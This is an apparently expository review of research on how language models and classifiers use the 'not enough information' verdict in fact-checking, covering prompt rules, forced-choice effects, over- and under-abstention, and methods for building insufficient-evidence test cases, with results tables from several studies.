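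According to Saeed and Razniewski, a model without the rule would treat claims that the evidence doesn't address as contradicted, making the articles look less accurate than they are. The effect could be large. For articles by GPT-5 mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 30.5% of claims were NEI and 1.2% were Refuted. If the checker had labelled a tenth of those NEI claims Refuted, the share of Refuted claims would have more than tripled.

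Saeed and Razniewski did not test the prompt without the rule, so they did not measure its effect. They did use a program to search the explanations of Refuted verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention" and change the matching verdicts to NEI, which affected 2.3% of the Refuted verdicts. The true share that should have been NEI could be higher, because an explanation can describe missing information in other words, or lower, because "the text does not mention 1920 and gives 1850" describes a real contradiction.

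The other figure comes from a human review of 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia. The reviewer agreed with 27 of 33 Refuted verdicts, compared with 29 of 33 Supported and 31 of 33 NEI. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the lower agreement on Refuted to the difficulty of distinguishing evidence that contradicts a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. The sample is small, and the paper's figures are inconsistent, since it also reports that the reviewer considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted.

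#### Claims that something did not happen

JSFactCheckBench can count a lack of evidence as support for a negative claim. One such claim is that Japan's weather agency made no announcement of extreme heat starting in April 2024. If none of the candidate pages mentions such an announcement, the guidelines from Niwa and colleagues require the label Supported, with no passage as evidence. Under the LLMpedia rule, the label would be NEI.

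The convention makes some sense, because most imaginable announcements never happened and a page rarely lists what an agency has not announced. Under a strict rule, nearly all claims of this kind would be NEI. But the convention makes the label depend on how likely the announcement was in the first place and how thorough the search was, neither of which is in the text. The search kept at most ten pages and left out PDF files, a common format for official notices.

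The convention also treats a claim and its opposite inconsistently. If pages that don't mention an announcement support the claim that there was none, they should also refute the claim that there was one. But the guidelines make an exception only for the negative claim, so the positive claim would be NEI under the general definition.

The prompts that Niwa and colleagues gave to the models don't mention this convention, so a model that follows them and answers NEI will lose the point. The paper does not report how many claims this affects. Other negative claims in the test set have real evidence. For example, a page stating that a gift tax exemption system would remain in place directly supports the claim that no decision to abolish the exemption had been announced.

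#### Complete records

An omission from the evidence can sometimes settle a claim. A complete list of US presidents refutes the claim that Benjamin Franklin was president because his name isn't on it. The LLMpedia rule, taken literally, would require a verdict of "not enough information" for this claim.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, define when a missing entry justifies a "no". Let S(q) be the range of cases that a question asks about and S(E) the range that the evidence covers. The answer is "no" if the evidence is complete for S(E) and

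S(q) ⊆ S(E)

which means that everything the question asks about falls within what the evidence covers. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Suppose somebody asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the titles in the prompt contains the phrase. If the titles are the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they are the top 20 search results, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

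Min and colleagues tested three small models on 2,500 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same question and facts, but only one had evidence that was complete for the question. The table shows how often each model wrongly answered "no" when the evidence was incomplete, then how often it wrongly answered "unknown" when the evidence was complete.

| Model | Plain prompt | Rule stated | Rule stated, reasoning first |
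|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 37% / 22% | 27% / 13% | 28% / 4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76% / 1% | 45% / 5% | 25% / 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% / 12% | 13% / 20% | 12% / 8% |

This is better evidence for a rule about silence than anything in *LLMpedia*. With a plain prompt, all three models often treated silence as a denial, and they did so less often when the prompt stated the rule. But the questions had only two possible answers, and larger models may behave differently.

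The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether it was complete. With the rule in the prompt and reasoning before the verdict, they got both cases in a pair right only 6% to 15% of the time, usually because they treated the partial source as complete. When the text stated whether the list was complete, they got 95% to 100% of pairs right. A prompt writer who knows that a register is complete, or that a list is only an extract, should therefore say so in the prompt.

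#### Sources that would probably mention it

Most sources are neither complete registers nor random extracts, so the strength of silence as evidence is a matter of degree. It depends on how likely the source would be to mention the event if it had happened. In terms of probability:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

Suppose the odds are even that an agency made a certain announcement. If it didn't, a reliable source will almost certainly not report one. If the agency's website carries 95% of its announcements, finding nothing there lowers the odds to 1 to 20. If a web search would find a real announcement only half the time, finding nothing lowers them only to 1 to 2. The numbers are invented, but this difference is why finding nothing can justify Refuted in one case and NEI in another.

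AVeriTeC's guidelines apply similar reasoning without the numbers. Annotators may choose Refuted without a direct contradiction if the claim is extremely unlikely, but should choose NEI if they feel any doubt. Schlichtkrull and colleagues give several examples:

- One claim is that Kenya's Covid curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence. Annotators found no earlier one, but records of it might never have reached the internet, so the verdict is NEI.
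- Another is that India's government announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic. Silence on its usual channels would refute this, but those channels don't publish in English and the annotator could have missed an announcement in another language. The verdict is again NEI.
- "Shakira is Canadian" is Refuted because so much has been written about her that a connection to Canada would have come up.

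FEVER's guidelines label the Shakira claim "not enough information" when the annotator has only one sentence, which calls her Colombian. AVeriTeC's different label is also reasonable, because its annotators could search the web for anything about her. A checker that sees a single passage should usually follow FEVER, since one passage omits almost everything about its subject.

### Partly supported claims

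The evidence may settle one part of a claim and leave another open. Suppose the claim is "The bridge opened in 1932 and took eight years to build". If the evidence confirms only the opening date, the verdict is "not enough information" (NEI). If it also shows that construction took six years, the verdict is Refuted.

AVeriTeC has the same rules for claims that annotators cannot split. The whole claim is Refuted if any part is refuted, NEI if no part is refuted but at least one is unsettled, and Supported if every part is supported.

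This works for most claims joined by "and", but not for all. If the claim is that a museum closes on Mondays and on Tuesdays, and the text states that it closes one day a week, each part alone is NEI because the museum could close on either day, but together they contradict the text. Claims about causes are another exception. For "Alice has never lost an election because she always supports cheese subsidies", AVeriTeC's annotators judge the causal link, so the claim can be NEI even if the evidence confirms both her election record and her support for the subsidies.

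An overstated claim can also look partly supported. "Every train was late" is Refuted if the evidence is that nine of the ten trains were late, but NEI if the evidence is only that nine trains were late, with no total given.

The NEI label alone doesn't show how much of a claim the evidence covers. A claim with nine confirmed details and one unconfirmed detail gets the same label as a claim the evidence doesn't address at all. In JSFactCheckBench, annotators mark the smallest piece of text that would have to change to make a Refuted claim correct, but for NEI they mark the whole claim. Prompting the model to name the part that lacks evidence gives the user something specific to look up.

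## How a third verdict changes a model's answers

Suppose the claim is that a museum café sells beer, and the evidence gives only the café's opening hours. With three verdicts, the correct answer is Not Enough Information (NEI). A forced-choice prompt allows only Supported or Refuted, so either answer is wrong. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) lists prompts with and without NEI as the two standard settings for testing checkers.

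Offering NEI lets a model answer correctly when the evidence leaves a claim open, but the model may also choose NEI when the evidence settles the claim. This error is *overuse*. The opposite error, *underuse*, is answering Supported or Refuted when the evidence leaves the claim open. One model can make both errors on the same test set.

### Where undecidable claims go under forced choice

The clearest count comes from the inference classifier that Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues compared with language models on scientific claims. Their scoring rule ignored the classifier's "neutral" probability, so in practice it nearly always had to choose between two verdicts. Of the 1,025 NEI claims, it labelled 447 Supported, 531 Refuted and only 47 NEI, a *recall* of 0.05. (Recall is the share of the claims with a given gold label that the checker labels correctly.)

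In one case, "neutral" had 97% of the probability. The rule divided the remaining 3% between support and contradiction, and support got 55% of it, above the 52% threshold, so the verdict was Supported. "Neutral" had more than 90% of the probability in 61.5% of the 978 errors. In most of these errors, therefore, the classifier's output indicated that the evidence was insufficient, but the researchers' rule discarded that information.

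They chose the rule because the classifier scored five sentences separately, and they did not want four irrelevant sentences to outweigh one that settled the claim. They also tried a rule that returned NEI when no single sentence gave strong support or contradiction, but it scored lower (0.645 against 0.724) on the claims they used for tuning. None of those claims had the gold label NEI, so any NEI verdict was counted as wrong.

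Language models may lean towards one of the two verdicts. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, tested three models that are now long out of date. They took 2,290 yes-or-no questions, each with a text, and turned every question into two statements, one true and one false. Judging either statement requires the same facts, so an unbiased model should make about as many errors on the true statements as on the false ones.

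| Model | True statements judged False | False statements judged True |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

One question was whether you would hire someone with dyscalculia, a difficulty with arithmetic, for surveying work. GPT-3.5 answered "False" to the true statement, then explained that the text could not definitively settle it. It seems to have used "False" to mean "not shown to be true". This is a single example, and every statement had a definite gold label, so the study does not measure how models answer undecidable claims. Song and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training but did not test this.

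Llama 2, another old model, also seems to have replaced NEI with False. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) reports Llama 2's closed-book verdicts on true health claims under two prompts. With one prompt, the model labelled 41% of the claims NEI and 22% False. With the other, it labelled 1% NEI and 69% False. The share it labelled True changed only from 35% to 30%.

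Other conditions make Supported more likely. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) warns that a model can mistake evidence on a claim's topic for evidence that the claim is true. The small open models that Niwa and colleagues tested also shifted towards Supported when the prompt included the chatbot's original answer. The direction of the errors depends on the model and the prompt, so anyone who has to use forced choice can check it by counting the verdicts on a sample of undecidable claims.

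### Correct verdicts lost when NEI is offered

None of these studies tested a model on the same fact-checking claims and evidence with and without the NEI option while keeping everything else the same. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, using logic problems, in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave models a set of facts and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion was true or false. They then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third label and an instruction that asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined".

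The facts proved half of the 1,000 conclusions true and the other half false, so "Unknown" was never correct. Half of the problems came from FLD, a set of artificial logic puzzles that can take up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, whose problems are shorter and in ordinary English. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the remaining answers, which are nearly all wrong verdicts.

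| Problems and model | Correct, two labels | Correct, three labels | "Unknown" | Wrong, two labels / three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78% | 53% | 42% | 22% / 5% |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 62% | 23% | 69% | 38% / 7% |
| FLD, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 77% | 54% | 39% | 24% / 7% |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | 75% | 19% | 13% / 5% |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 72% | 22% | 16% / 6% |
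| FOLIO, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 88% | 79% | 15% | 12% / 5% |

On average, the models answered "Unknown" to 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. The public versions of these models may behave differently. A partner company ran the models on its own computers, and Ling and colleagues report that this changed the models' performance considerably.

The paper treats the drop in accuracy as a fault and calls it "Abstention Inflation", but wrong verdicts also fell, from about 21% to 6%. Of every seven "Unknown" answers, roughly four replaced a correct verdict and three a wrong one. A user who acts on every verdict might accept fewer correct verdicts in exchange for fewer wrong ones.

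The models could also tell decidable problems from undecidable ones to some extent. On 600 other undecidable problems, they answered "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. On decidable problems, they chose it more often as the number of reasoning steps grew, though the rate could exceed 20% even with one to three steps. Moving "Unknown" within the list of labels changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option causes the effect, rather than the word "Unknown". When they replaced the word with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new label almost as often. But the researchers still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", so the models may have treated the odd label as standing for "undetermined". One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The test would be more convincing if the instruction had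 not mentioned a third possibility.

#### Knowing and guessing

Ling and colleagues then took the problems that a model had called "Unknown" and made it choose True or False. It was right about 66% of the time. Some of those answers would have been lucky guesses. If a model can solve a share α of the problems and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy P is

P = α + (1 − α) / 2, so α = 2P − 1

With P at 0.66, α is 0.32, so the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined. This estimate may be too high for ordinary use, because the follow-up prompt told the model that the problem "can be reasoned out", which a user with a real claim usually doesn't know.

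A correct forced answer can also come from incomplete reasoning. In one problem, the facts imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The conclusion that Jack is an iPhone is therefore false if he cannot be both. With three labels, GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing required Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". With two labels, it answered "False", which was scored as correct.

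Ling and colleagues treat this as the model reaching the right answer and then failing to give it. But the model showed only that Jack need not be an iPhone, not that he isn't one, so "Uncertain" fits its reasoning. If it had to choose between True and False, the same reasoning would probably lead it to False, since "not proven" is closer to False than to True. So some of the accuracy that a model loses when a prompt offers NEI may have been luck.

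#### When the extra verdict raises accuracy

Whether NEI raises or lowers overall accuracy depends on how many claims are undecidable. Let n be their share, r the share of them that the model correctly labels NEI, and l the accuracy it loses on the other claims when NEI is available. Under forced choice, all the undecidable claims count as errors, so offering NEI raises accuracy if

n × r > (1 − n) × l, or n > l / (l + r)

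With the averages from the logic problems, r is 0.851 and l is 0.198, so the threshold is about 0.19. If fewer than about 19% of the claims are undecidable, forced choice gives higher accuracy. The threshold will differ for other models and claims. Accuracy also penalizes an unnecessary NEI as much as a false accusation, but other scoring rules can weight the two differently.

This helps to explain why one team in a fact-checking competition removed the NEI verdict. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) describes the team's system for AVeriTeC, where NEI accounted for 7.0% of the development claims and conflicting evidence for 7.6%. On 200 claims, a prompt with all four verdicts was right 41.5% of the time, while versions limited to Supported and Refuted were right 70.5% to 73.5% of the time. The team concluded that it was "always best to guess another label". That was a sensible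 way to raise the score, but it guaranteed a wrong verdict on every claim that the evidence could not settle. Because the test removed both NEI and conflicting evidence, it also cannot isolate the effect of NEI.

Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Global-Liar*, an older closed-book study, where they find that forcing a choice makes models less accurate. They asked versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to label news claims "true", "false" or "unclear". When they removed "unclear", the models had F1 scores of 54 to 78 out of 100 on the claims they had previously called unclear. The scores were 87 to 91 on the claims the models had labelled "true" or "false" when they had all three options.

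The comparison doesn't support this, because the two scores are for different claims. The claims a model calls unclear are probably harder, so it would do worse on them under any prompt. The study gives better evidence of which correct verdicts can be lost. All 300 claims in the main test were either true or false, but the March 2023 version of GPT-4 labelled 9 true claims and 19 false ones unclear, and the June version labelled 42 true claims and 12 false ones unclear. Updating a model can therefore change how often it declines to judge and which claims it declines to judge.

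### NEI as a seventh label

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using 15 models and 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and all date from 2024 or early 2025. The researchers added NEI to PolitiFact's scale of six verdicts: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for false claims that are also ridiculous.

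In one condition, the model received only the claim and the name of whoever made it, although some models could search the web. In the other, a program also searched a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and put the three, six or nine closest matches in the prompt. GPT-3.5 had written the summaries, and each ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the prompt contained the gold label if the search found the right summary.

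The table gives macro-F1 over the six truth labels for seven of the models.

| Model | Claim only | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The summaries raised macro-F1 by 233% on average, and supplying three or nine instead of six usually made little difference. Without summaries, three of the four models with built-in reasoning scored higher than comparable models, by 0.06 on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower. Web search helped GPT-4o much more, but 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict.

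A model could score well in DeVerna and colleagues' test by copying the verdict printed in the summaries, so the result doesn't establish their conclusion that models can match evidence to the correct label when they have good information. They report no test with the same summaries and the verdicts removed. The small Llama scored only 0.38 even when the summaries included the answer, so it did not reliably copy the verdict.

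#### How often the models chose NEI

With summaries in the prompt, the models typically used NEI for fewer than 10% of claims. DeVerna and colleagues counted an NEI verdict as correct when the search had missed the claim's own summary and as wrong when the search had found it. They calculated recall and *precision*, the share of a model's NEI verdicts that are correct. Accuracy was high, but precision and recall were low.

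This can happen because the search found the right summary for 97% of the 6,137 claims, leaving only about 184 without it. A checker that never answered NEI would be 97% accurate at detecting missing summaries, with a recall of 0. A checker that answered NEI for 10% of claims, or about 614, would have a precision of only 30% even if those included all 184 claims with a missing summary.

The low scores still point to two kinds of error. Low recall means that the models often gave a truth label when the right summary was missing, and low precision means that many of their NEI verdicts came when it was present. The second error probably explains many of GPT-4o's misses with nine summaries. It matched PolitiFact's verdict on 86% of claims, although the prompt contained that verdict for 98%. When it chose a truth label, it was usually right, with an average precision of 0.97 across the six labels.

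The test has a weakness because a missing summary doesn't always mean the evidence is missing. PolitiFact often checks similar claims, and a summary about one could settle another. Some of the apparent failures to answer NEI may therefore be correct verdicts.

The models used NEI nearly twice as often for Pants on Fire claims as for claims in general. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the models may have been responding to failed searches, which were also more common for these claims. This is plausible, but they did not separate the effect of failed searches from other differences between the claims. For example, some Pants on Fire claims are about a video or an image that the models could not see.

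The NEI rates in the two conditions are not comparable because the definition of NEI changes along with the evidence, as it does in the templates of Niwa and colleagues. Without summaries, the model is told to use NEI if it doesn't have enough information, but with summaries, it is told to use NEI if the summaries are not relevant.

### Overuse and underuse in different models

The three small language models in the study by Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues recognised NEI claims far better than the classifier, but two of them gave that verdict too often. All three received the same five sentences as the classifier, and their prompt defined NEI as evidence that neither clearly supports nor clearly contradicts the claim.

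| Checker | NEI claims labelled NEI | NEI claims labelled Supported | Share of all verdicts that were NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 96% | 35 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 65 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 179 | 48% |

The correct share of "not enough information" (NEI) verdicts was 50%. Qwen3 gave NEI for 34% of the claims with the gold label Supported. Llama did so for 24% of the Supported claims and 40% of the Refuted ones. Mistral gave NEI about as often as it should have, but not always for the right claims.

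Some of this apparent overuse may be correct, because the prompt may have left out the evidence for a few claims. The program that chose the five sentences found at least one annotated evidence sentence for 94% of the tuning claims. The comparison with the classifier also depends on where the claims came from. All the NEI claims came from CliniFact, a set of clinical claims. On SciFact, where every test claim was Supported or Refuted, the classifier was 74% accurate and the language models were 70% to 78% accurate.

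Larger models are not always better at recognising NEI claims. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) had models search a collection of texts up to three times, then give a verdict and cite their evidence. Among models without extra training, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters had lower NEI recall than those with 3 billion. Qwen2.5 7B labelled many NEI claims Refuted.

On a stricter score in the same paper, only Qwen's results drop consistently. The table gives the share of NEI claims for which both the verdict and the cited evidence counted as correct, though the evidence requirement was looser for NEI than for the other labels.

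| Model | FEVEROUS | EX-FEVER | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 27% | 24% | 54% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36% | 43% | 32% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 49% | 34% | 43% |

On this score, the larger Llama did slightly better than the smaller one on every test set. The two models also come from different releases, so size is not their only difference.

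The larger Qwen was better at the other verdicts. On FEVER, it scored 31% for Supported claims and 23% for Refuted ones, compared with 5% and 2% for the smaller Qwen. The smaller Qwen may have recognised more NEI claims partly because it often failed to find evidence and then answered NEI whether or not the claim was decidable. He and colleagues did not test this.

### Known and suspected causes

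The classifier's scoring rule is the best-established cause of underuse of the "not enough information" verdict, because the saved probabilities show exactly how the rule turned "neutral" into Supported or Refuted. The causes inside language models are less certain.

He and colleagues attribute the lower NEI recall of larger models to overconfidence. They measured the scores that models assigned to their chosen verdicts, and most were close to certainty. Verdicts with higher confidence were more often correct for Supported and Refuted, but not for NEI. These results don't show that overconfidence made the larger models choose NEI less often. He and colleagues also describe Qwen's error as a confusion between the meanings of NEI and Refuted, but this describes the error more than it explains it.

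There is better evidence that training affects how readily a model chooses NEI. Ling and colleagues compared four sizes of the open model Gemma before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made the two smaller models answer "Unknown" more often to decidable problems, although it also made them more accurate. In the two larger models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the difference in "Unknown" answers mostly disappeared. Their explanation is that training rewards a model equally for declining an impossible problem and a hard one, but they did not examine the training data to check this.

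Training examples can also reduce underuse of the third verdict, but they can make a model withhold a decision even when the evidence is sufficient. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), models acted as investigators who had to decide whether the evidence in a file was enough to close a case. Gemini 3.8 Flash closed 97% of the cases with the evidence intact and 93% at the strongest level of evidence removal. The small open model Qwen3.5 9B closed 87% in both conditions. A model that the researchers trained for the task closed 26% after the removal, but only 51% with the evidence intact. A version trained without examples of cases that should stay open closed 87% with the evidence intact and 86% after the removal.

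Some overuse of NEI comes from the software around the model. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues paired the classifier with each language model and returned NEI whenever the two disagreed, expecting this cautious rule to prevent mistakes. With Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but replaced 133 correct ones, and macro-F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The classifier recognised NEI so poorly that its disagreement was weak evidence of a mistake.

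The program that reads the model's output can have a similar effect. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) counts any answer that its program does not recognise as NEI. A model that prints a long explanation instead of a label could then appear cautious and earn points on claims whose gold label is NEI. As with refusals, recording unreadable answers separately avoids this.

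## How test cases with insufficient evidence are made

When annotators label a claim Supported or Refuted, they usually record the passage that settles it, which a researcher can then put in the prompt as evidence. A claim with the gold label Not Enough Information (NEI) has no such passage, so someone has to choose what text to pair with it, and that choice largely determines how hard the case is. The lack of information is obvious if the evidence block is empty, but a model may wrongly answer Supported when given a page on the claim's subject.

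The pages that the annotators read are the natural evidence to give with a "not enough information" (NEI) claim, if the makers of the test set kept them. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues instead used a search program and gave every claim, whatever its gold label, the five highest-ranked sentences. This kept the form of the evidence from revealing the verdict, although the prompt also included each sentence's relevance score, and low scores might have hinted at NEI. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* leaves out the NEI claims in its test sets because they would have needed a search for documents.

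### Five texts for one claim

Take the claim "The architect of the Sydney Opera House was born in Copenhagen". Two facts settle it: Jørn Utzon designed the building, and Utzon was born in Copenhagen. To turn the claim into an NEI case, a test maker can replace those facts with any of five texts:

| Method | Text in the prompt | What makes the case easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| Empty marker | "No evidence available." | There is nothing to judge |
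| Unrelated passage | "Honey bees dance to show where food is." | The topic is obviously wrong |
| Retrieved near miss | "Arne Jacobsen, the architect of the SAS Royal Hotel, was born in Copenhagen." | Many of the claim's words appear, but the architect is a different one |
| Non-deciding sentence from the right document | "The Sydney Opera House opened in 1973." | The subject is right, but the architect is missing |
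| Chain with one fact removed | "Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen." | The model may remember what Utzon designed |

The near miss, the non-deciding sentence and the broken chain are *hard NEI* cases, in which the evidence is on the claim's topic but does not settle it. They are closer to what a checker meets in practice, since a search program seldom returns evidence on an unrelated topic.

Hard cases are also more likely to have the wrong gold label. A search for near misses may return an obituary of Utzon that settles the claim. The broken chain is NEI only if background knowledge is strictly banned, and a reader allowed to use common knowledge could reasonably answer Supported. People therefore need to check hard cases, but not cases with an empty marker.

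### FEVER's missing evidence

To train the classifier in their first system, Thorne and colleagues needed texts for FEVER's NEI claims. FEVER defines NEI claims as ones that nothing in Wikipedia settles, so in principle any sentence from it would do. They tried two methods, one taking a sentence at random from all of Wikipedia and the other taking a sentence from the page their search program ranked closest to the claim.

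| NEI evidence in training | Right label, annotated evidence | Right label, evidence from search | Right label and right sentences, evidence from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.0% | 50.4% | 23.5% |
| Sentence from the closest page | 80.8% | 52.1% | 32.6% |

Training on random sentences appeared to work better when the classifier received the annotated evidence. The NEI claims in that test had no annotated evidence, so they were presumably also paired with random sentences, which are easy to recognise. In the full system, the search program supplied sentences related to each claim, and the classifier trained on random sentences often answered Supported or Refuted when those sentences were not enough to decide. The gap is widest in the last column because an NEI verdict earned credit without any evidence sentences, so missing NEI claims lowered that score especially sharply.

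When trained on the easier cases, the main classifier scored higher in the artificial test but lower in the realistic test. A simpler classifier performed about equally well in the full system with either method.

### Deleting part of the evidence

A test maker can also remove part of a passage that settles a claim. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, did this with claims from FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC (which is built from Wikipedia edits). Their program deleted either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one, such as a date, number, adjective or subordinate clause. In one example, the claim dates the film *Colombiana* to 1 October 2001, but the evidence dates it to 1 October 2011. With the year deleted, the evidence no longer refutes the claim.

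Three older classifiers, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, judged claims using the shortened evidence. The test set includes only claims that all three had judged correctly with the full evidence, with 1,000 cases for each of three outcomes. Human annotators then decided whether the remaining text was enough to judge each claim.

| How the classifiers treated the remaining evidence | Cases in which annotators found it insufficient |
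|---|---|
| All three as sufficient | 430 of 1,000 |
| They disagreed | 823 of 1,000 |
| All three as insufficient | 972 of 1,000 |

The classifiers were nearly always right when they agreed that something was missing, but they often failed to detect gaps. The researchers deliberately collected equal numbers of each outcome, so the figure of 430 is not an error rate for deletions in general.

The classifiers detected a missing date most often, in 63% of cases, and a missing adverb least often, in 21%. For example, one claim was that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. If the evidence shows only that he revised it, the correct verdict is strictly "not enough information", but the missing word is easy to overlook.

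The classifiers recognised an entirely wrong passage more easily. When Atanasova and colleagues replaced the evidence with the passage for another claim that shared the most words with the original claim, the classifiers answered NEI for 82% to 85% of FEVER claims.

Deleting evidence does not always produce an NEI case. In 775 of the 3,000 cases, the remaining text was still sufficient, usually because the deleted part had nothing to do with the claim and sometimes because the remaining text repeated the deleted information. Lists of evidence are also incomplete. When Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to find every relevant sentence for a sample of FEVER claims, they found that the ordinary annotators had identified 72% of them. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, mostly about his films, so deleting only the recorded sentence would leave the claim well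 supported.

Passages shortened by these deletions can also be used for training. When Atanasova and colleagues added them to the training data, BERT's macro-F1 on the HOVER cases with deletions rose from 58 to 75 out of 100, and its score on the ordinary HOVER test rose by about one point.

### Training on one method and testing on another

The methods are hard to compare across studies because the claims differ as well as the evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* solves this with a procedure called NEI-CAP, which keeps the claims the same and changes only the text attached to the NEI cases. The researchers made five versions of a test from SciFact's scientific claims and abstracts. Each version has 76 Supported, 40 Refuted and 61 NEI cases. The NEI evidence is one of the following:

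- an empty marker
- an unrelated passage
- non-deciding sentences from predictable positions in a document
- a near miss, found with a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the claim
- non-deciding text from a paper that SciFact links to the claim ("right document" below)

Two annotators checked 250 of the automatically made near-miss and right-document cases. They confirmed 223 as NEI but found that the evidence supported the claim in 14 and refuted it in 13, so about one in nine had the wrong gold label. They classed 195 of the 223 as hard, and most of the rest were off topic. The researchers had kept the claims in 54 of the hard cases out of training, and they used those cases as a separate test. The annotators agreed well on whether a case was NEI (kappa 0.74) but poorly on how the evidence was insufficient.

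The researchers then trained the classifier DeBERTa on one kind of NEI evidence at a time and tested it on every kind. The table gives the F1 score for the NEI verdict, averaged over three training runs. The last column gives the share of the 54 checked cases that the classifier labelled NEI.

| NEI evidence in training | Empty marker | Unrelated passage | Near miss | Right document | Checked hard cases |
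|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty marker | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Predictable position | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Unrelated passage | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 22% |
| Near miss | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 69% |
| Right document | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 68% |

After training on empty markers, DeBERTa answered NEI for every empty marker but for no near misses or unrelated passages, so it had apparently learned to detect missing text rather than missing information. It labelled 87% of the checked hard cases Supported and the rest Refuted, and gave NEI an average probability of about 1%. Two other classifiers, RoBERTa and SciBERT, also scored 1.000 on empty markers and 0.000 on near misses and right-document cases in each of their five training runs.

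Training on hard cases worked better but did not produce a good checker. The DeBERTa model trained on right-document cases had a macro-F1 of only 0.39 over all three verdicts, even when tested on NEI evidence of the same kind.

Despite the zeros on other hard NEI cases, the DeBERTa trained on empty markers recognised 90% of 114 further cases, each with a non-deciding excerpt from the paper that contained the deciding evidence. The classifier may have learned to answer NEI whenever the text was short, since these excerpts averaged 24 tokens, compared with 217 in the checked near-miss and right-document cases and 2 in the empty markers. RoBERTa also seems to have learned a similar shortcut. After training on sentences from predictable positions, it recognised all 114 cases but was right on only 0.9% of the same claims when they came with their deciding evidence, so it probably answered NEI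 to nearly everything in that test.

Recognition of the checked hard cases rose to only 18% after training on a mixture of the three easy kinds, but it reached 77% with a mixture of the two hard kinds and 92% with a mixture of all five. Even with all five, F1 was higher on empty markers (0.90) than on near misses (0.80).

The researchers repeated a small part of the experiment outside science. On FEVER, a simple classifier based on word counts scored 1.000 on empty markers and 0.000 on near misses. On HOVER, where they removed one fact from each chain, the scores were the same. Nobody checked these cases by hand, and some of the shortened chains may still have been enough to settle the claim, so most of the evidence comes from SciFact.

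### A prompted model on the same cases

The same study also tested Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from 2024, first zero-shot and then after further training. A program compared the probabilities the model gave to the three labels instead of reading a written answer. The researchers trained the model on 831 examples and changed only the evidence for the 294 NEI claims among them. The scores after training are averages of five runs.

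| Qwen2.5 7B | NEI F1, empty markers | NEI F1, near miss and right document | Checked hard cases labelled NEI | Refuted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% | 0.532 |
| Trained on empty markers | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% | 0.645 |
| Trained on the two hard kinds | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% | 0.784 |
| Trained on all five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% | 0.795 |

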